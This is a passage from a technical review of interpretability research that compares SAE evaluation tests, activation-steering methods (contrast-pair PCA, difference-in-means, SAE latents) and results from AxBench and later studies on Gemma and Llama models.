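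RAVEL tests whether one can change a single fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others. SCR (spurious correlation removal) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all professors are male and all nurses are female. It then removes the latents for gender and measures how much better the classifier recognizes the profession. TPP is the probe-removal test from the ICA Lens study.

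Because a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. Scores from probing for a single feature with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with this match. For features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, the correlation was 0.01, as it should be.

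TPP's correlation with true quality was −0.03 with ten latents removed and 0.60 with 500. SCR's correlation fell from 0.65 with ten to −0.64 with 500. Even with ten removed, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Explanation scores and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin couldn't check them against known features.

Chanin also tracked SAEs as they trained on Gemma 2 2B. Scores on TPP and SCR with 500 latents removed fell during training, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. The most reliable test was a version of probing on 113 datasets, based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues.

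Small differences between SAEs were hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, including some settings of TPP and sparse probing, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

The audit most directly weakens the finding that ICA beat public SAEs on TPP, because ICA did best when the test removed few features, which is where TPP is noisiest and tracked true quality worst. Liu and Han's sparse-probing results, in which ICA beat PCA and performed about as well as SAEs, come from a sounder test.

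The broader advantage of SAEs over single coordinates is also fairly well supported. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, SAEs reach 72% accuracy and single coordinates 65%, a gap about twice the smallest reliable difference. The advantage of SAEs over PCA in explanation scores may be real too, but SAEs trained on a random model score nearly as well, so it is weak evidence about what the language model has learned.

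Chanin's audit covered only SAEs, so it doesn't show how the tests behave on PCA, ICA or semi-NMF. Semi-NMF's concept-detection scores come from a separate test and can't be put on the same scale. The 113-dataset probing test would be a good way to compare all four methods, using the same number of features for each and splitting signed components into positive and negative parts.

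## Steering: principal components of contrast pairs against SAE latents

For steering, researchers apply PCA to the differences between paired activations to get one direction for a chosen concept, rather than to decompose a layer in general. With an SAE, they search an already trained dictionary for a latent that matches the concept.

### From contrast pairs to a steering vector

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, call their procedure linear artificial tomography (LAT). For honesty, it has six steps.

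1. Put each of a set of statements into two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and one telling it to pretend to be dishonest.
2. Run the model on both and record the activations at the same token and layer.
3. Subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and divide each difference by its length.
4. Reverse the sign of every second difference, run PCA, and keep the first principal component.
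5. Use a few labeled examples to fix the sign, because PCA can't tell which end of the axis is the honest one.
6. Choose a layer and a strength α on separate examples, and add α times the direction while the model runs.

For a concept such as happiness, the researchers prompt the model to consider the amount of happiness in a scenario and record the last token's activation. They can pair scenarios at random, without labels, and 5 to 128 pairs are usually enough.

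Difference-in-means replaces steps 3 to 5 with a plain average of the differences, honest minus dishonest. The sign is then correct from the start.

### When the top component is the wrong one

Suppose the differences average (1, 0), where the first coordinate is the concept and the second is a nuisance, such as the topic of the text. Around this average, the coordinates vary independently with variances of 0.1 and 4. The mean of many differences points along (1, 0), which is correct. PCA without mean subtraction looks instead at the average square along each axis, called the second moment:

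concept axis: 1² + 0.1 = 1.1

nuisance axis: 0² + 4 = 4

The top component is (0, 1), so steering with it would change the topic but not the concept. Nuisance differences of opposite sign cancel in the mean, but PCA uses their squares, which add up.

The mean is still inaccurate when there are too few pairs. With 100 pairs, its second coordinate is typically off by 0.2, which tilts the direction by about 11 degrees. With 16 pairs, the tilt is about 27 degrees.

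PCA finds the concept in this example only if the average difference is longer than about 1.97. If the average is (3, 0), the second moments are 9.1 and 4, and the top component is correct. But standard PCA software subtracts the mean first, which leaves variances of 0.1 and 4, so the top component no longer points along the concept. Reversing the sign of every other difference prevents this. The differences then average roughly zero, so subtracting the mean leaves the second moments close to 9.1 and 4.

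Dividing each difference by its length also helps, because it stops a few large nuisance differences from dominating the result. In the original example with Gaussian noise, the second moments become about 0.43 and 0.57. The first principal component still follows the nuisance direction, but by a smaller margin.

PCA is most useful when nobody knows which member of each pair has more of the concept. Differences taken in random order average to about zero, but PCA can still find the axis if the concept dominates the variation, because it squares the differences and so ignores their signs. Reversed labels don't affect PCA for the same reason, but they do affect the mean. If 30% of the labels in the original example are wrong, the mean shrinks to (0.4, 0), and its typical tilt with 100 pairs grows from 11 to 27 degrees. PCA can also return several components for a concept that spans more than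 one dimension. For a single direction from correctly labeled pairs, the mean is the safer choice.

Zou and colleagues compared PCA, difference-in-means and logistic regression on pairs of scenarios in which one is more pleasant than the other, using the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They tested whether each method's direction could pick out the more pleasant scenario, whether adding it changed the sentiment of the model's text, and whether removing it lowered accuracy. Logistic regression was the most accurate classifier, but its direction barely changed the text. Difference-in-means did best overall, and PCA also did well on all three tests. The data suited PCA because one component dominated the variance.

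The effects on honesty were more modest. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, adding the LAT direction raised multiple-choice accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Zou and colleagues reached 47.9% and 54.0% with a contrast vector, which is the difference between the activations under a truthful and an untruthful prompt, recomputed for every input. However, this method takes more than three times the computation and doesn't involve PCA.

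### Steering with an SAE latent

With an SAE, one first has to find a latent. People search published descriptions such as those on Neuronpedia, look for latents that are more active on texts with the concept, or test what each latent does to the output. They then either add the latent's decoder direction d or clamp its code to a chosen value α:

adding: x′ = x + αd

clamping: x′ = x + (α − c)d

Here c is the latent's current code. Clamping amounts to encoding the activation, replacing c with α, decoding, and adding back the SAE's reconstruction error. If c is 30 and α is 100, clamping adds 70d and plain addition adds 100d. The two methods are identical when the latent is inactive.

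### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared these methods with fine-tuning and prompting on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a matching latent, at least according to the latent's label.

For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the researchers added 72 ordinary responses from the model being steered. The trained methods learned from these 144 examples. The detection test used about 72 further texts, including hard negatives that contain a related word in a different sense.

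For steering, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 strengths. GPT-4o mini gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is again the harmonic mean of the ratings. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and method, and reported the score on the other five.

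The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, 2B model only | Not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
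| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting steered best, and its lead was largest on the 9B model, where it scored about 1.07. Of the methods that add one direction, only ReFT-r1 came close to fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means but better than PCA and LAT. When each method was compared with SAEs concept by concept, counting ties as half a win, difference-in-means won 59% of the time, LAT 46% and PCA 43%.

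Good detection did not lead to good steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst steering methods. Choosing the SAE latent that best detected the concept on the 144 examples raised the SAE's AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering score fell slightly. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914, so the detection scores should be interpreted with some caution.

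AxBench is weak evidence about principal components of contrast pairs, because neither of its PCA methods used matched pairs. The method labeled PCA in its results takes the top component of activations from texts that all contain the concept, after subtracting their mean. This subtraction removes whatever the texts have in common, including the concept if it is equally strong in all of them. The remaining variation is mostly differences between tokens. If tokens with massive activations were included, the top component could be the direction of those activations.

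Its version of LAT subtracts the activations of randomly paired tokens. About half of these pairs come from texts with the same label, so their differences don't capture whether the concept is present. The other half differ in topic, wording and position as well as in the concept. This resembles the example above, where PCA picks the nuisance direction. Zou and colleagues recommend pairs that are alike except for the concept, and a benchmark that used such pairs could rank LAT higher.

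AxBench is a fairer but imperfect test of SAEs. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the labels, which were often shallow descriptions of single tokens. The steering operation does not explain the poor result, since clamping did worse than addition, averaging 0.088.

### Choosing latents by what they do

A latent's description usually comes from the text that activates it, which may be a poor guide to its effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score a latent's input and output behavior separately. They multiply the latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix (the logit lens) and keep the 20 tokens the latent promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on this list.

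The output score requires running the model once. The researchers amplify the latent strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked token from the list. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

(1 − r/V) · p

and subtract the value without steering. A latent that makes one of its own tokens the likely next word scores close to 1.

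A latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 that is active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent at layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few latents scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones.

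Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, leaving out latents with low output scores.

| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

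Part of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe appeared before any filtering. At layer 31, the unfiltered score was already 2.8 times the published one, and the filter added only another 21%. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused the first increase. Whatever the cause, scores from separate runs of AxBench are hard to compare.

When the filter removes a latent, it also removes that latent's concept, so the filtered SAE average covers only concepts whose latents influence the output, while ReFT-r1's average covers all concepts. Scoring every method on the same remaining concepts would show how much of the gap the filter closes. The result is still useful for choosing a latent, because the output score takes little compute and a latent with a low score will probably not steer the model.

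An SAE may also spread one concept over several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) presents evidence that steering with the latents most correlated with a behavior is not the best choice. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction often worked about as well, even when they ranked lower in correlation, so adding them can recover missing parts of the concept.

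### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They used the 9B Gemma 2 chat model and SAEs with about 131,000 latents at layers 17 and 32. They started with posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums rather than descriptions written by a language model. The forums cover subjects from cooking to law, and users label their own posts with tags such as "baseball".

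Their procedure matches latents to tags as follows.

1. For each post, calculate the share of tokens on which a latent is active. If it exceeds a threshold, the latent predicts the tag.
2. Score every pairing of a latent and a tag with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is, using the best threshold for each pairing.
3. Drop tags that appear on too few posts, with a cutoff of 50, and latents with an output score below 0.001.
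4. Keep the 50 best pairs for each forum.

They then clamped each latent at 20 strengths from 100 to 575, with 20 instructions per strength, and rated the answers with AxBench's scoring system. They used cross-validation to choose the strength for each pair. When the tag was "alcohol", the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking. That answer scored 1.5. When the tag was "China", the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with sights in Beijing. That answer scored 0 because it ignored the instruction.

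On several forums, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score of about 0.6 that AxBench reports for this model. Prompting was still better overall, but the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone. Jørgensen and Hansen plot these results without listing the averages. They tuned their settings only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums are a check against overfitting.

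In the ablations, removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, and sparser SAEs did not steer much better than less sparse ones. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected latents their original Neuronpedia descriptions, these latents still beat randomly chosen ones, so the improvement doesn't come only from clearer labels.

AxBench and the reply disagree mostly because they select latents differently. AxBench averages over randomly sampled descriptions, so it measures how well a typical labeled latent steers. The reply searches every combination of latent and forum tag, keeps the 50 best, and leaves out tags without a good latent. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing latents by how well they detect a concept, without success, but they had to pick one for every concept, however poor the best match was. A large SAE can contain some latents that steer well even if most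 do not.

The choice of concepts also affects the scores. Prompting also scored higher on the forum tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to work into an answer. LoRA might have scored higher on the tags too, but Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from AxBench instead of training it on them. Their results therefore don't establish that SAEs match LoRA on the same concepts.

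Steering strength is not a good explanation for the different results. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose it separately for each concept. The reply did use more instructions to choose the strength, which reduces noise. Clamping is also an unlikely explanation, since it did worse than addition in AxBench.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that the judge probably rated too low. For example, with the tag "spain", the model wrote a code example in Spanish, and the judge gave it a zero for the concept. In a small trial, students tended to give some ratings higher than the judge's, but there was no clear sign that the judge favored one method.

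With this method, Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well using public SAEs. Their result is best read as evidence that well-chosen latents can steer one model. It doesn't show that SAEs steer better than contrast pairs, because they did not run difference-in-means or LAT on the forum tags.

### What each method needs

Contrast pairs require a concept that someone can name and write examples for, but no trained dictionary. AxBench's 144 examples cost less than one cent per concept, and computing the direction takes one pass over the examples. Difference-in-means requires a label for which side of each pair has the concept, while LAT can work with a few labels to fix the sign.

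Steering with an SAE latent requires an SAE trained on the right model and layer, but there is no need to train one if someone has already published it. Finding a latent can take more computation than making a contrast vector. Computing output scores for a small Gemma Scope SAE takes one run of a short prompt for each of its 16,384 latents, and the reply's procedure generates 20,000 answers for one layer and one forum. That procedure also uses labeled posts, so it loses much of the advantage of training an SAE without labels.

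An SAE's dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody thought to write examples for, and one search can yield many directions. Semi-NMF falls between contrast pairs and SAEs, since Shafran and colleagues found steerable components using only 200 sentences. PCA on a layer's ordinary activations needs the least preparation, but there is little evidence that its components steer well. When Cunningham and colleagues patched names, PCA needed larger edits than SAEs did.

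### Why an SAE can misread a steering vector

Encoding a contrast vector with an SAE to see which latents it contains can be misleading. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They made a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) at layer 14 of the 2B Gemma 2 chat model, then encoded both this vector and a vector of zeros with a Gemma Scope SAE.

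| Latent | Code for the corrigibility vector | Code for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The two sets of codes are nearly the same, so they mainly reflect the encoder's offsets. The steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the offsets outweigh it. Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem, because the offsets compensate for components that all normal activations share, and subtracting one activation from another removes those components.

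For example, suppose a latent's code is ReLU(u + 86), where u is the activation's projection onto the encoder direction. Normal activations have u close to −86, so the code is close to zero. If u is −84 with the concept and −86 without it, the codes are 2 and 0. The steering vector is the difference between these two activations, so its u is 2 and encoding it gives 88. Encoding ten times the vector gives 106, which is even further from the true change of 2.

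A steering vector also needs negative codes to represent decreases in latent activity, but an SAE's codes are always zero or positive. Of the latents that were active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2% were more active on the side without the behavior, so the steering vector should lower their codes.

An SAE can also represent a decrease in one latent as a positive activation on another latent that points the opposite way. Latent 14004 was active on prompts without corrigibility, so the steering vector points away from it. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either side of the contrast pairs, but its direction is nearly opposite to that of latent 14004, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. The SAE therefore assigns the vector a positive activation on latent 3517, although it is more natural to say that the vector suppresses latent 14004.

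Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding both activations in each pair and subtracting their codes, which would give the correct answer of 2 in the example. The SAE then receives only normal activations, and the differences can be negative. They had not tested whether a vector rebuilt from these differences still steers, and errors from the two encodings could add up. One could instead search for a sparse combination of decoder directions that rebuilds the vector. This avoids the encoder's offsets, but the search has to allow negative codes and select between nearly opposite latents.

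### Predicting where steering will work

Choosing a layer and a strength usually means trying many settings, and two studies from 2026 explore faster methods. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applies the model's final normalization to the activations at each layer, multiplies the result by the model's output matrix, and measures how often the correct next token scores highest (for example, "France" after "Paris is the capital of"). Computing this accuracy requires no training.

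Billa tested difference-in-means on 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, in five models. The highest accuracy at any layer correlated strongly with the largest increase in the target token's probability (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91). Below 5% accuracy, steering had almost no effect, and above 10% it was usually worth trying. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at layer 22 changed a completion about Big Ben's location to Paris, while steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect.

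The rest of the model responds roughly linearly to a small addition, so adding a steering vector raises the target token's probability if the output matrix turns that vector into a high score for the token. Logistic regression could classify the concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect.

Billa distinguishes three cases. If even a small trained network can't recover the answer from an activation, no steering method should work there. If the small network can recover it but the output matrix can't, difference-in-means should fail, though SAE latents might succeed. If the output matrix can recover the answer, difference-in-means should be enough. Nobody has tested the prediction about SAEs.

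Part of the high correlation between accuracy and steering effect comes from concepts where both are zero. Among concepts with accuracy above 10%, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it remained above 0.8 in larger models. Steering can also have little effect on a readable concept if the target word is already fairly likely. Accuracy for gender was 50%, but steering barely raised the probability of "she", which was already about 40%.

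The rule may not apply to longer text. In Billa's results, accuracy rises only in the last part of the network, but in AxBench, difference-in-means scored higher at the earlier of the two layers in both models. In the 9B model, it scored 0.322 at layer 20 of 42 and 0.158 at layer 31. Including a concept throughout an answer may require a change early enough for later layers to use, which a test of only the next token would not detect.

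In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to use the dictionary alone to predict how strongly an SAE latent must be steered. For each refusal-related latent they selected, they recorded the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts, and compared it with the latent's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbors in the dictionary.

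Latents in crowded regions needed less steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, −0.29 at layer 20 of the 2B model, and about −0.2 at two layers of Llama 3.1 8B. It disappeared at layer 24 of the 2B model, where the steered text often became incoherent. Crowding only helps to rank latents, since it explained almost none of the variation in the actual strengths.

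Khan and colleagues suggest that adding one direction also moves activations along neighboring directions, which may promote refusal too. If so, a latent that works at low steering strength may also be less precise. They did not measure side effects, so a low required strength is a reason to test a latent early but not to prefer it.
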